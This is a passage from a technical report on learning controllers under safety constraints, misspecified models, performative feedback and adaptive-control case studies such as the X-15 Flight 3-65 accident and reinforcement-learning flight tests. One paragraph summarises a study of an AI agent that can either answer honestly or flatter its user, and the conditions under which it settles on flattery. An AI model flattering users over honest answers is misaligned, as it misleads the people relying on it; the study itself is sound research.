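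Until it has ruled out wear, the agent has to keep the sum of u² at or below 2. A round at power u provides u²/2 nats of information, so all the safe experiments together provide at most 1 nat. This limit is the same whether the agent uses full power twice or very low power 10,000 times, so a longer run doesn't help.

Saligrama allows a probability of at most 1/T² that the machine ever overheats in T rounds, which is one in 100 million for 10,000 rounds. To keep the risk that low and still run a healthy machine at full power, the agent needs about 2 log T nats of evidence, or 18.4 nats in this case, but it can get only 1.

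An agent that never commits does best by spreading its budget evenly, with a power of 0.014 in every round, and earns 141 in total. An agent that knew the machine was healthy would earn 10,000. Saligrama's theorem gives a lower bound on how much of this gap of 9,859 must remain. The simplest version of the bound is ½e⁻¹ of the gap, or about 18 per cent, which is a regret of 1,800. The exact version also accounts for how rare mistakes have to be and gives 93 per cent, or about 9,200. For a million rounds, it gives 96 per cent.

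For this machine, even 93 per cent is too low. The best test adds up the observations, each multiplied by the power used. If the agent spends its whole budget, this sum averages 2 for a worn machine and 0 for a healthy one, with a standard deviation of 1.41 in both cases. To limit the chance of mistaking a worn machine for a healthy one to one in 100 million, the agent can declare the machine healthy only if the sum is 5.6 standard deviations below the worn average. A healthy machine passes that test about once in 70,000 runs, so almost the whole gap remains.

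The result depends partly on how strict the safety requirement is. If a 5 per cent chance of overheating were acceptable, the agent could run at full power for two rounds, apply the same test and clear a healthy machine 41 per cent of the time. It would still lose more than half of the gap, no matter how long it ran. Setting the limit separately for each period would not change this. Once the headroom is used up, the machine is over its limit in every later period, so the chance of overheating allowed in each period is also the chance allowed of committing wrongly.

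Regret also grows linearly in some regulation problems with quadratic costs. In one of Saligrama's examples, the agent sees the regulated state perfectly and has two actuators, but doesn't know which one drains a hidden reserve. If it avoids both, it regulates the state badly, but using either long enough to find out may exhaust the reserve.

In a related version, the agent knows that one actuator drains the reserve but isn't sure whether the other also drains it slightly. In long runs, the agent loses almost all the benefit of the second actuator even if the possible drain is only 1/√T per unit of use, where T is the number of periods (0.01 for 10,000 periods). A drain this small is very hard to detect, but it would add up to far more than the reserve if the agent used the actuator all the time.

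### What allows an agent to recover

Small changes to the machine can remove the obstacle. If it cools slightly and regains 0.01 of headroom per round, the available evidence after t rounds is 1 + 0.005t nats, which reaches 18.4 nats after about 3,500 rounds. In a run of a million rounds, the agent needs 27.6 nats, which it has after about 5,300 rounds, or about 0.5% of the run.

A sensor that measures the headroom itself, again with noise of variance 1, can help even more. After two rounds at full power, a worn machine has no headroom left and a healthy one still has 2. Unlike the effect the first sensor measures, this difference remains when the machine stops, so the agent can switch the machine off and keep taking readings. Each reading provides 2 nats, so about ten are enough.

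Both cases depend on whether the agent can repeat a safe experiment and keep learning from it. Saligrama proves that an agent can approach the best safe performance if, in addition, the unknown quantity stays fixed, each experiment returns the system to a state from which the next one is safe, and the loss shrinks as the estimate improves. The theorem covers a single unknown number and assumes that lower values always require more caution.

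A car that has to stop before a wall meets these conditions. Its maximum deceleration is unknown, and the reward in each trial is its starting speed. The car always brakes as hard as it can, which is the safest manoeuvre and also provides a measurement of its maximum deceleration. If the starting speed is based on the lower end of the confidence interval for that deceleration, regret is of order √(T log T), and the probability that the car ever hits the wall in T trials is at most 1/T².

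Certainty equivalence fails badly here because a car that brakes according to its best estimate hits the wall whenever that estimate of its braking power is too high, which happens in half of all trials. More data reduce the size of the overshoot but not its frequency. By the eleventh trial, the probability of at least one collision is 82 per cent. To avoid this, the car needs a safety margin that shrinks only as fast as the data reduce uncertainty about the brakes.

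Besides repeatable, informative experiments, the agent needs a safe way to move from the cautious controller to the better one. It may also need different experiments to rule out different alternatives, and there may be no single safe policy that rules them all out. Saligrama leaves open what happens in general when evidence grows without limit but more slowly than in proportion to T.

Limited evidence can still be useful when the agent doesn't have to settle on a single model. In another of Saligrama's simulations, one of eight components is faulty, and the agent has 36 rounds to look for it before the fault becomes dangerous. The agent must then divide its protective effort among all the components it still suspects, which reduces the machine's output. Protecting all eight gives an average reward of 0.157 per round, compared with 1 for an agent that knows which one is faulty. By ruling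 out components only on strong evidence, the agent cut its list to 3.6 components on average and raised its average reward to 0.389. It identified the faulty component in only about 11 per cent of the runs, but it never ruled out the faulty component in 100,000 runs.

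## When actions change the system and not only the data

The guarantees so far assume that the agent's model can fit the true system and that the system stays the same whatever the agent does. If the model can't fit the system, the estimates may still converge, but only to the best fit to the data that the agent's own policy produces. If the system responds to the policy, they can converge to an accurate description of a system that the agent has made worse. They may never converge if several agents learn at once or if the dynamics drift.

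### A wrong model has no single best fit

Suppose an agent in the scalar example is certain that a = 1 and estimates only b, but the true values are a = 1.2 and b = 1. Under a gain of k, the true closed-loop coefficient is 1.2 − k. The least-squares estimate of b, β, satisfies 1 − βk = 1.2 − k, so β = 1 − 0.2/k. This is 0.6 at a gain of 0.5 and 0.8 at a gain of 1, so the best-fitting model depends on the policy.

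If the agent keeps re-estimating b and recomputing its gain, β settles at 0.716 and the gain at 0.704, below the optimal gain of 0.794. Its loss is 1.983 per period instead of 1.952, and more data of the same kind will never close the gap, so its regret grows by about 310 every 10,000 periods. If a were 1.1, the regret per period would be 0.006 instead of 0.031, so small errors in the model do much less harm than large ones.

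Exploration makes the control worse in this example. If the agent adds noise of variance 1 to every input, its estimate of b improves to 0.834, but its gain falls to 0.667. The wrong gain now adds 3.4 per cent to the cost instead of 1.6 per cent, before counting the cost of the added noise itself. This happens because the low estimate of b had partly made up for the error in a, and now does so less. However, exploration also exposes the error. Without exploration, the model's prediction errors come only from the system's own noise. Exploration raises their variance by about 5 per cent, which an engineer who knows the noise level could notice.

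Lee, Rantzer and Matni (2024), in *Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification*, proved regret bounds for agents of this kind. Their agent assumes that A and B are a weighted sum of a few known matrices, perhaps learned from similar machines, and estimates only the weights. The assumed matrices are slightly wrong, by a distance d. If feedback alone provides enough information to estimate the weights, expected regret is at most of order

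log² T + d²T.

If it doesn't, the agent has to explore, and the term that grows with T is proportional to √d instead of d². The variance of the exploration noise never falls below a floor proportional to √d, because the bias would otherwise dominate the estimate in the weakest direction. This noise worsens control in every period. Ignoring constants, if d = 0.01, √d is 0.1 and d² is 0.0001. Both results assume that the agent starts with a stabilising controller.

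A slightly wrong model can still be the better choice for a short run, because the agent has less to learn. An agent that estimates everything has regret of order √T, which d²T exceeds once T passes about 1/d⁴. Ignoring constants again, that is 10,000 periods for d = 0.1 and 625 for d = 0.2. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of a cart balancing a pole, where the restricted model had 5 unknown weights and the full one had 20 unknown entries. Without exploration, restricted models with d between 0.1 and 0.2 started with much lower regret than the full model, but their regret later exceeded the full model's. When the agent had to explore, this happened quickly even with d = 0.05. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the full model alongside the restricted one and switching to it once its confidence region is small enough, but they did not analyse this.

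### Equilibrium with a wrong model

Economists have a general name for the point where such an agent settles. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define it by two conditions:

- The agent's policy is optimal given its beliefs.
- Its beliefs put all their weight on the models that best fit the data this policy generates. "Best" means the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth, which for normal errors of known variance is the smallest average squared error.

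They proved that every game with finitely many actions and outcomes has at least one such equilibrium, under mild conditions on the agents' models, and that if behaviour converges, it converges to one of these equilibria. These beliefs can stay wrong even if the agent never stops experimenting, unlike the self-confirming estimates of an agent with a correct model class.

One example is a monopolist who can charge 2 or 10 for a product that costs nothing to make. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so average revenue is 68 or 20. The monopolist fits a straight demand line, but considers only intercepts between 33 and 40 and slopes between 3 and 3.5. The true line has an intercept of 42 and a slope of 4, both outside those ranges.

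If the monopolist always charges 2, the best fit has an intercept of 40 and a slope of 3. This model predicts sales at 2 exactly, but it also predicts sales of 10 at a price of 10, for a revenue of 100, so the monopolist wants to switch. If the monopolist always charges 10, every model that fits predicts a revenue of at least 53 at a price of 2, so the monopolist wants to switch back. In the only equilibrium, it charges 2 in 35 out of 36 periods and 10 in the rest, and believes that both prices earn 66.7. It keeps testing the worse price indefinitely without ever correcting this belief.

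A wrong model can also produce the right behaviour. In another of their examples, a worker facing progressive taxes believes that the marginal rate is constant. If the worker fits a line with an intercept, its slope matches the true marginal rate at the chosen level of effort, so the worker chooses the right effort. If the worker instead assumes that tax is proportional to income, the fitted rate is the average rate, which is lower than the marginal rate, so the worker works too much. An agent choosing an action therefore mainly needs its model to be right about the effect of small changes in that action.

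Later work extends the idea to problems with a changing state. Esponda and Pouzo (2015), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, consider agents who don't know how one state leads to the next, and point out that experimentation can then have negative value. Zhu and Han (2026), in *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria*, show how to calculate these equilibria with coupled linear programmes. A problem may have several equilibria. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) shows that an agent using posterior sampling can end in either of two self-confirming outcomes, each with a definite probability, so two identical agents in identical environments may behave differently for ever.

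*Epistemic Traps* (2026) applies the same equilibrium to an AI agent that can answer honestly or flatter the user. With a correct model, the agent ends up honest whenever honesty has the higher chance of reward. With the paper's wrong model, honesty is the only equilibrium if its chance of reward is above one half and that of flattery is below one half, which is half as large a range of cases. This theorem covers one particular wrong model and doesn't measure how often real systems behave this way.

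### Predictions that change what they predict

In all of these examples the truth itself stays fixed. But a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative and describe them with a map from each model θ to the distribution of data D(θ) that follows when someone deploys it. They distinguish two goals:

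- A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that it generates. Refitting it to those data changes nothing.
- A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when every model is judged on the data it would generate itself.

Their simplest example is a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the outcome is heads with probability ½ + μX + εθX, where the forecast is ½ + θX. The term εθX is the effect of the forecast on the outcome. Refitting to the data from the current model replaces θ by μ + εθ, so

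|(μ + εθ) − (μ + εθ′)| = ε |θ − θ′|.

Each refit multiplies the distance between any two models by ε, so repeated refitting converges if ε is below 1. With μ = ε = 0.2 and a first model of 0, refitting gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on, approaching the stable point μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) restates the general condition as εβ/γ < 1, where ε limits how far the data distribution moves per unit of change in the model, β limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. People must respond weakly and smoothly to the model, and the loss must have a well-defined minimum.

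The optimal model for the coin is μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.333, with an average squared error of 0.183 compared with 0.188 for the stable model. When X is +1, the optimal model forecasts an 83 per cent chance of heads, but heads comes up 77 per cent of the time. The stable model forecasts 75 per cent, which is correct. The optimal model has a lower error because its exaggerated forecast pushes the outcome closer to certainty, which makes it easier to predict. A performatively optimal model is therefore best only by the chosen loss, and a designer who wants probabilities that match how often heads comes up might prefer the stable one.

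### When no single model is stable

Many institutions act on a forecast only when it crosses a threshold, so a tiny change in the model can have a large effect. Schools in Wisconsin, for instance, give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, and this raises their actual chance. Perdomo and colleagues give an extreme case in which the outcome is 1 if the forecast is at most one half and 0 if it is higher. No forecast is stable in this case, and a forecaster who refits to the latest outcome alternates between 0 and 1 forever, with the largest possible error every time.

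In this example, averaging over all past outcomes solves the problem. Starting from 0, the forecasts are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2 and so on. They approach one half, where the squared error is 0.25 instead of 1. Farina and Perdomo proved a more general result. Suppose a learning algorithm's average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, and each new case is handled by one of its past models, picked at random. This mixture is nearly stable however people respond to it, even if their response changes abruptly. Its gap from exact stability is at most the algorithm's regret divided by the number of rounds T, which is of order 1/√T for convex losses and log T/T for strongly curved ones. The proof uses the same martingale argument as the one for least squares, because the algorithm chooses each model before it sees the outcome.

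Randomising is necessary in general because a single stable model may not exist, and even when one does, finding it can be computationally intractable. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) proves that a stable mixture can be turned into a single stable model under the older, stricter conditions. The result also requires people to respond to the particular model the forecaster draws rather than to the mixture. It guarantees only that the forecaster has no reason to retrain, and doesn't limit how much harm the forecasts do.

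### A policy that changes the dynamics

The difference between stable and optimal can be much larger in control than in the coin example. Suppose that people help to steady a system but make less effort as the controller does more. Deviations then last longer under a higher gain, so a = 1 + ck, where c measures how strongly people respond. The agent knows that b = 1 and estimates a accurately. It computes the optimal gain for that value of a, then repeats both steps once people have adjusted.

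| Response of people | Gain where refitting settles | Cost there | Best gain | Cost of best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (c = 0) | 0.62 | 1.62 | 0.62 | 1.62 |
| Moderate (c = 0.5) | 1.18 | 2.88 | 0.78 | 2.56 |
| Strong (c = 0.9) | 8.90 | 81 | 0.95 | 10.5 |

Refitting converges in every row. With c = 0.5, the gain goes from 0.62 to 0.90, 1.03 and 1.10, roughly halving the remaining distance each time. But when people respond strongly, refitting converges to a cost almost eight times as high as necessary. The agent sees that deviations persist and corrects harder, people do less in response, and deviations persist even more. At the end, the agent's estimate of a and its prediction of its own cost are both exactly right, but it wrongly assumes that a would stay the same under a lower gain.

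Cai, Han and Cao (2024), in *Performative Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, give conditions under which a unique stable policy exists. In their model A varies randomly from period to period around a fixed average, and the policy affects the distribution of this variation. The controller uses a fixed stabilising gain and adds a weighted sum of recent disturbances, and the agent adjusts the weights. A unique stable choice exists, and repeated optimisation converges to it, if

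Σ ε(t) [ν(t+1) + … + ν(T)] < μ.

The sum runs over periods t from 0 to T − 1. The sensitivity ε(t) measures how much a change in the policy shifts the distribution of A in period t. The weights ν measure how strongly this shift affects the cost in each later period, and μ is the curvature of the total cost. Early sensitivities matter more because a change in the early dynamics affects every later state.

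If the system is strongly stable, these effects fade, and keeping the sum of the sensitivities below a limit is enough. In an unstable system they grow. If every A has norm at least ζ > 1, the condition can hold only if ε(t) is below a constant divided by ζ^(T−t) − 1. For ζ = 1.1 and 60 periods, the limit on the first sensitivity is about 3,000 times lower than that on the last. For the condition to hold in an unstable system, people must therefore respond very little at the beginning, though they may respond much more near the end.

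Cai and colleagues tested this on a simulated investor who trades ten stocks over 60 days and whose trades influence prices. They used the same set of sensitivities in rising, falling and random order. All three versions converged when the dynamics were stable, but only the rising version did when they were unstable. The controller in their algorithm observes each period's A directly, and B doesn't respond to the policy, so the results don't cover an agent that also has to estimate the dynamics from noisy data.

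### Looking for the best policy instead of a stable one

To find the best gain in the table, the agent has to learn how a changes with k. Adding noise to the inputs doesn't help, because people respond to the policy and not to each input. The agent has to try different policies and wait for people to adjust.

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, take this approach. Their algorithm deploys slightly different policies, compares the rewards they earn, and adjusts the policy toward higher reward. They prove that it reaches a near-optimal policy in polynomial time. The objective includes a bonus for randomness in the policy, and this bonus must be large relative to the environment's response.

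Experiments with policies can take a long time. In the example with c = 0.5, an agent at the stable gain of 1.18 might compare gains of 1.13 and 1.23, which have average costs of 2.81 and 2.95. With Gaussian noise, it would need about 9,000 periods at each gain to separate the two averages by two standard deviations. If it instead compared its estimates of a, which differ by 0.05, it would need about 2,700. An agent that models people's response can therefore learn faster than one that only compares results, if its model is right. *Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization* (2025) anticipates the response in a similar way when distributions change according to nonlinear dynamics, although it searches for a single best decision rather than a feedback rule.

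Randomising over past policies solves the problem of stability less fully in reinforcement learning than in prediction. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) considers an agent whose policy affects both its rewards and how states follow one another. A mixture of policies is globally stable if no other policy would earn more in the environments the mixture creates. It is locally stable if no change of action looks better on average in the states the agent already visits. Mandal proved that a simple algorithm reaches local stability at a rate of 1/√T however the environment responds. But in one example, a mixture is perfectly locally stable while every mixture falls short of global stability by at least a fixed amount.

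The two differ because another policy may lead to states that the current one rarely reaches, where different actions would work better. Mandal shows that an algorithm can come close to global stability if policies can change the transition probabilities only within a limited range, ε_P, but some error remains however long the agent learns. If the agent discounts each future period by a factor γ, the algorithm's remaining error is at most of order γε_P/(1 − γ)³. No algorithm that learns only from the agent's own trajectories can guarantee an error below the order of γε_P/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, these bounds are 900 and 9 times ε_P, ignoring constants, so the size of the unavoidable error is still quite uncertain.

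### Many learners at once

Economists encountered this kind of feedback decades earlier, in economies where people's forecasts affect the outcome they are forecasting. Suppose farmers plant more when they expect a high price, and the actual price is 5 − 1.5 times the expected price, plus noise. If they expect 2, the price averages 2. Ignoring the noise, if farmers start by expecting 3 and then always expect last season's price, their expectations go to 0.5, 4.25 and −1.4, further from 2 each time. If they instead expect the average of all past prices and their first guess, their expectations approach 2, going to 1.75, 1.96, 1.98 and 1.99.

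Let T(θ) be the outcome that follows when everyone believes θ. An equilibrium is a fixed point of this map, which Evans and McGough (2020), in *Agent-level Adaptive Learning*, use to describe economies where people forecast with simple linear models. Averaging over t observations moves beliefs by

[T(θ) − θ]/t.

Under the differential equation, beliefs near the equilibrium move back toward it if the slope of T is below 1, and economists then call the equilibrium expectationally stable. With several beliefs, stability requires every eigenvalue of the derivative of T to have a real part below 1. Refitting to the latest data alone converges only if the slope is between −1 and 1. The farmers' slope is −1.5, so averaging converges but refitting to the latest price doesn't. In 1989 Marcet and Sargent used a differential equation of this kind to establish when least-squares learning converges in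 a broad class of linear economic models.

Convergence can be extremely slow. The distance to equilibrium shrinks like t to the power −(1 − slope). With a slope of 0, the distance halves when the amount of data doubles. With a slope of 0.9, halving it takes about a thousand times as much data, so an economist with a few decades of data might reasonably conclude that the economy wasn't converging.

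Newer results cover learners with different goals. Farina and Perdomo's theorem extends to several forecasters who affect one another's data, and Mandal's local guarantee extends to games with any number of players. Global stability is harder to prove in games, and Mandal proves an approximate version only for games in which a single function describes every player's incentives. The players' models may also be wrong. *Learning, Misspecification, and Cognitive Arbitrage in Linear-Quadratic Network Games* (2026) studies agents who each fit a simplified linear model to the combined influence of their neighbours, and defines equilibrium by the same two conditions as Esponda and Pouzo.

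### Escapes from equilibrium

Even an expectationally stable equilibrium may not last if the learners discount old data. The best-known example, which Esponda and Pouzo also use, is a government that sets inflation. Unemployment is 5 per cent on average and falls by half a point for every point of inflation the public didn't expect. The government wants low inflation and low unemployment. It believes that unemployment depends on inflation itself, not on surprises. The public always anticipates the government's policy correctly.

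Since policy can't surprise the public, the best choice is zero inflation. But random shocks still move inflation unexpectedly, and unemployment falls when they push it up. The government therefore estimates that each point of inflation lowers unemployment by half a point. Starting from zero inflation, it chooses 2 per cent, then 2.4 and 2.48, and settles at 2.5. Unemployment is still 5 per cent on average. Each extra point of current inflation raises the government's next choice by only 0.2 points, so this equilibrium is firmly stable under ordinary least squares.

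Cho, Williams and Sargent found in 2002 that a government that gives old data less weight will repeatedly escape from this equilibrium. An escape begins when an unusual run of shocks makes the link between inflation and unemployment look weak, and the government lowers inflation a little. The public anticipates the change, so unemployment doesn't rise. In the government's data, inflation has now varied without affecting unemployment, so the estimated link weakens further. If policy has recently varied as much as the shocks, the estimate falls by half and the chosen inflation rate drops from 2.5 to about 1.3 per cent. This drop adds more variation of the same kind, and inflation quickly falls to nearly zero.

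Inflation doesn't stay low. Once policy is steady again, only the shocks move inflation, so the estimated link returns to one half and inflation slowly climbs back. If the government gives all data equal weight, such episodes die out, because any single run of shocks has less effect on the estimate as data accumulate. Bursting in adaptive controllers is similar, but there the escape makes the system unstable, while here it happens to lead to a better policy. In both cases, a long calm period is weak evidence that an agent with a short memory will keep behaving the same way.

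### Dynamics that drift

If the dynamics drift by themselves, an agent that discounts old data has to keep exploring to replace what it discards.

Suppose that b follows a random walk whose steps have variance q, and that a changes along with it in the invisible direction, so the closed loop under the optimal gain stays the same. The agent adds noise of variance s² to its input and discounts its data by a fraction g per period, which gives it a memory of about 1/g periods. With system noise of variance 1, the error in its estimate of b has a variance of approximately

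g/(2s²) + q/(2g).

The first term comes from noise in a limited sample, and the second comes from outdated data. The table uses s² = 0.01 and q = 10⁻⁶. With this q, b typically moves by 0.1 in 10,000 periods.

| Memory in periods | Variance from noise | Variance from drift | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

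The best memory balances the two terms, with g = s√q, which gives an error variance of √q/s. More exploration therefore allows a shorter memory and a smaller error. With the costs from the earlier sections, the loss per period is about 2.618s² from the noise plus 0.17√q/s from the error. This total is lowest when s² is about 0.001, where it is 0.008 per period, or 0.5 per cent of the optimal cost.

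This loss is small but persistent, because the exploration noise can't fade as it does for fixed dynamics. Regret therefore grows in proportion to T. In this calculation, the lowest achievable loss is proportional to the cube root of q, the variance of the drift, so it doubles when q increases eightfold. An agent that stops exploring to avoid the loss from the noise risks bursting.

Forgetting old data can't correct for the agent's own influence. The agent in the performative example could track the parameter a very closely with a short memory and would still end up at the gain of 1.18, because it would treat the change it caused as drift. An engineer can distinguish performative change from ordinary drift by going back to an earlier policy for a while. If people respond only to the current policy, a performative change reverses once they have readjusted, while ordinary drift would not be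 expected to.

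## Learning controllers in aircraft, data centres and robots

On real machines, as in the theory, deliberate experiments have usually done little harm, and the worst problems have come from controllers acting on wrong inferences. One aircraft with an adaptive controller broke up in flight. Engineers have since done much of the learning in simulation and restricted what a learning controller may do on the real machine.

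### The X-15's adaptive controller

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft of the 1960s. A B-52 bomber released it at about 14 km, and on some flights it climbed above 100 km, where its control surfaces had almost no air to push against. The effect of a given surface movement, which corresponds to b in the scalar example, therefore changed greatly within minutes. On two of the three aircraft, the pilot selected the gains. The third, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96.

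NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the MH-96 adjusted its gain without estimating the dynamics. The controller raised the gain until the control loop began to oscillate slightly, a sign that the gain was at the edge of stability, and lowered it whenever the oscillation exceeded a set size. In the scalar example with a = 1, the edge is at a gain of 2/b, so finding the edge in effect measures b. The small oscillation served as exploration, and pilots rarely noticed it.

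The method works only if excess gain is the sole cause of the oscillation and the controller can always detect it. Neither was true on the X-15. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's stick movements contained some of the same frequencies and made the controller lower its gain unnecessarily. Very large signals saturated the electronics and masked the oscillation, so the gain rose past the limit of stability.

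Too little movement could also cause the controller to set the gain too high. In ground tests, play in the linkages hid the oscillation, so the gain drifted up. When a larger movement took up the play, the pilot's controls shook briefly. This resembles bursting on a small scale. Engineers fixed the problem by slowing the servos and making the gain fall faster.

The MH-96's fallback protected only against gain that was too low. Fixed-gain channels ran alongside the adaptive ones and kept the total gain high enough for acceptable handling. The upper limit on gain suited thin air but was far too high for dense air. On two flights, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll because pitch and roll shared the same control surfaces, and pitch control was using their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second.

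In 65 flights, only two lasting faults affected the adaptive system's performance. Pilots preferred it to fixed gains outside the atmosphere and during re-entry, but rated the two about equally elsewhere. Thompson and Welsh report in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* that pilots could not tell a constant damping ratio of 0.5 from one that varied but stayed above 0.3. Similarly, a moderately wrong gain adds little to the cost in the scalar example. Thompson and Welsh doubted that most aircraft needed adaptation, because fixed gains had given satisfactory handling beyond Mach 6.

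### Flight 3-65

On 15 November 1967 the X-15-3 broke up during its descent, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) call it the only aerospace flight accident in which the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control died.

One minute after launch, arcing in the motor of a scientific experiment began to disturb the aircraft's electrical system, and the noise lowered the MH-96's gain. Thompson and Welsh explain that this would have mattered little in the atmosphere. But the average gain also switched on and off the small rocket thrusters that steered the aircraft in thin air. The thrusters came on at 90 per cent of the maximum gain and went off at 60 per cent, so they were off for most of the time that Adams needed them, and no indicator showed this.

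Adams eventually switched to manual thruster control but apparently misread the attitude display, which had two modes. The aircraft turned until it was at right angles to its flight path, and it entered a spin at an altitude of about 73 km.

During the spin, large commands and fast rotation masked the oscillation that would normally have lowered the gain, and the gain rose to its maximum. The aircraft came out of the spin at about 37 km and fell into denser air, which made the surfaces more effective, so the gain needed to drop quickly. In the scalar example, a gain of 1.9 is just stable when b is 1, but if b rises to 1.2, the closed-loop factor becomes −1.28 and deviations grow by 28 per cent per period. On the X-15, the surfaces began swinging back and forth at their maximum rate. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds later, according to the timeline in *The Human Factors of an Early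 Space Accident* by Barshi, Statler and Orr.

| Stage | Main failure | Adaptive controller's part |
|---|---|---|
| Climb | Arcing in an experiment that nobody had tested for flight conditions | None in causing it, but the noise lowered its gain |
| Near the peak | Automatic thrusters off, no warning to the pilot | Its low gain switched them off |
| Start of descent | Pilot misread the display and turned the aircraft sideways | Indirect, because the pilot had to steer manually |
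| After the spin | Surfaces oscillated at their maximum rate | Its gain was too high and did not fall |

Barshi and colleagues identify the missing equipment tests as an underlying cause. The immediate cause, they write, was that neither the aircraft's design nor ground control warned the pilot, Adams. Controllers saw the telemetry become erratic but kept telling him that the flight looked good. They could very likely have saved the aircraft by aborting the mission. Adams also forgot to disengage the MH-96 when he switched to manual control, a step the procedure required. In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) likewise trace the loss of control to electrical, instrument and flight-control failures that together shaped the pilot's decisions.

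The adaptive controller therefore made the emergency worse at two points, but didn't start it. Barshi and colleagues conclude that its final oscillation produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft. Thompson and Welsh note that faster actuators or separate surfaces for pitch and roll would have prevented this problem, but still hold that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved".

The accident is weak statistical evidence against adaptive control. The three aircraft made 199 flights, 65 of them adaptive, so even if every flight was equally dangerous, a single fatal accident had about a one-in-three chance of happening on an adaptive flight. The mechanism behind the accident is stronger evidence, and engineers had already seen it.

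### A modern controller in a simulated X-15

Forty years later, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, simulated the aircraft with a reconstruction of the MH-96 and with a newer controller. They represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface. With the MH-96, the simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, left its planned path and went into a spinning dive. With the newer controller, it completed the manoeuvre.

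The new controller starts from LQR gains computed at ten points along the planned flight path. An adaptive term then corrects for differences between the aircraft's behaviour and that of a stable reference model. When a control surface reaches the end of its travel, the controller estimates the error caused by that limit and excludes it from learning. Otherwise, it would adapt to the saturated actuator as if the aircraft itself had changed. The adaptive parameters also have an upper bound.

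The simulation by Dydek and colleagues doesn't support their conclusion that all of the roughly 200 flights would have been safe with modern controllers. It tested a surface losing most of its effect, whereas in the accident noise lowered the gain and switched off the thrusters. Their description of the actuators limits how far the surfaces can move but mentions no limit on how fast, although the surfaces reached their speed limit in the final oscillation. The simulation also has no pilot misreading a display, and it did not reproduce the recovery from the spin. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) present their later analysis more cautiously, as a study of how the events "might have led" to the crash.

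In simulation, the new controller handled a severe actuator fault in a detailed aircraft model. It also has a stability proof, which the MH-96 lacked, but the proof can cover only the faults its assumptions describe.

### A business jet that starts without a model

Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to the learning loop in this report. *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* describes their flights in a Cessna Citation II whose controller began each trial with no estimate of the aircraft's dynamics and had to follow commands for the rate of pitch or roll.

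The controller first moved the control surfaces in a fixed pattern for 20 to 25 seconds, without feedback, and added a small sine wave to keep the data informative. Recursive least squares fitted a linear model to the response. The controller then estimated the future cost as a quadratic function of the state, as in LQR, and chose inputs to reduce it. In the first ten trials, it learned and then flew with fixed parameters, while in the last eleven it kept learning as it flew.

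| Method | Axis | Trials | Missed the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn, then fix the parameters | Pitch | 7 | 2 |
| Learn, then fix the parameters | Roll | 3 | 3 |
| Keep learning | Pitch | 3 | 0 |
| Keep learning | Roll | 8 | 0 |

Both pitch failures involved inverted model parameters, and in one of them the controller's commands were inverted too. The wrong-sign error from the scalar example therefore also occurred on a real aircraft. In two of the roll failures, the aircraft deviated from level flight, and in one of these the learning phase was too short. Konatala and colleagues describe the roll axis as unstable, so 20 seconds without feedback is riskier in roll than in pitch.

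All five failures came in the first ten of the 21 trials, which would happen only about 1 per cent of the time if failures fell at random. The improvement was therefore probably real, but continuous learning may not be the reason, because the team was also adjusting the test signals and the length of each phase during the early trials. The last eleven trials all succeeded, but that is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 24 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

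The tests also did not show whether the controller could adapt to a sudden change during a manoeuvre. Pilots lowered the landing gear or flaps and trimmed the aircraft before switching on the controller, which then learned each configuration from scratch. It handled all of them, with some oscillation when the flaps were fully extended.

Although the controller had no model, its designers had a detailed simulator of the aircraft, based on flight data (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024, *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*). They used simulations to choose how fast the controller should forget old data and how to weight errors against control effort, then tested its code on real-time hardware and in the aircraft on the ground. In flight, the controller handled one axis at a time, starting from steady flight and within the aircraft's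 certified envelope, while engineers could monitor its data live. The team didn't test engine failures, turbulence or interaction with a pilot. Konatala and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration has never certified an adaptive flight controller for use in national airspace.

*Nonlinear adaptive longitudinal controller and flight qualities validation for a business aircraft* describes a design for another business jet. It combines a fixed-gain controller, kept in the loop for stability, with online least squares and a neural network that corrects the remaining errors. Like the fixed-gain channels on the X-15, the fixed-gain controller operates all the time, so there is no need to decide when to switch to it.

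### Cooling data centres

Controllers can learn more safely in data centres than in aircraft. Temperatures change slowly compared with the motion of an aircraft, and a short period of inefficient cooling costs money but need not damage anything.

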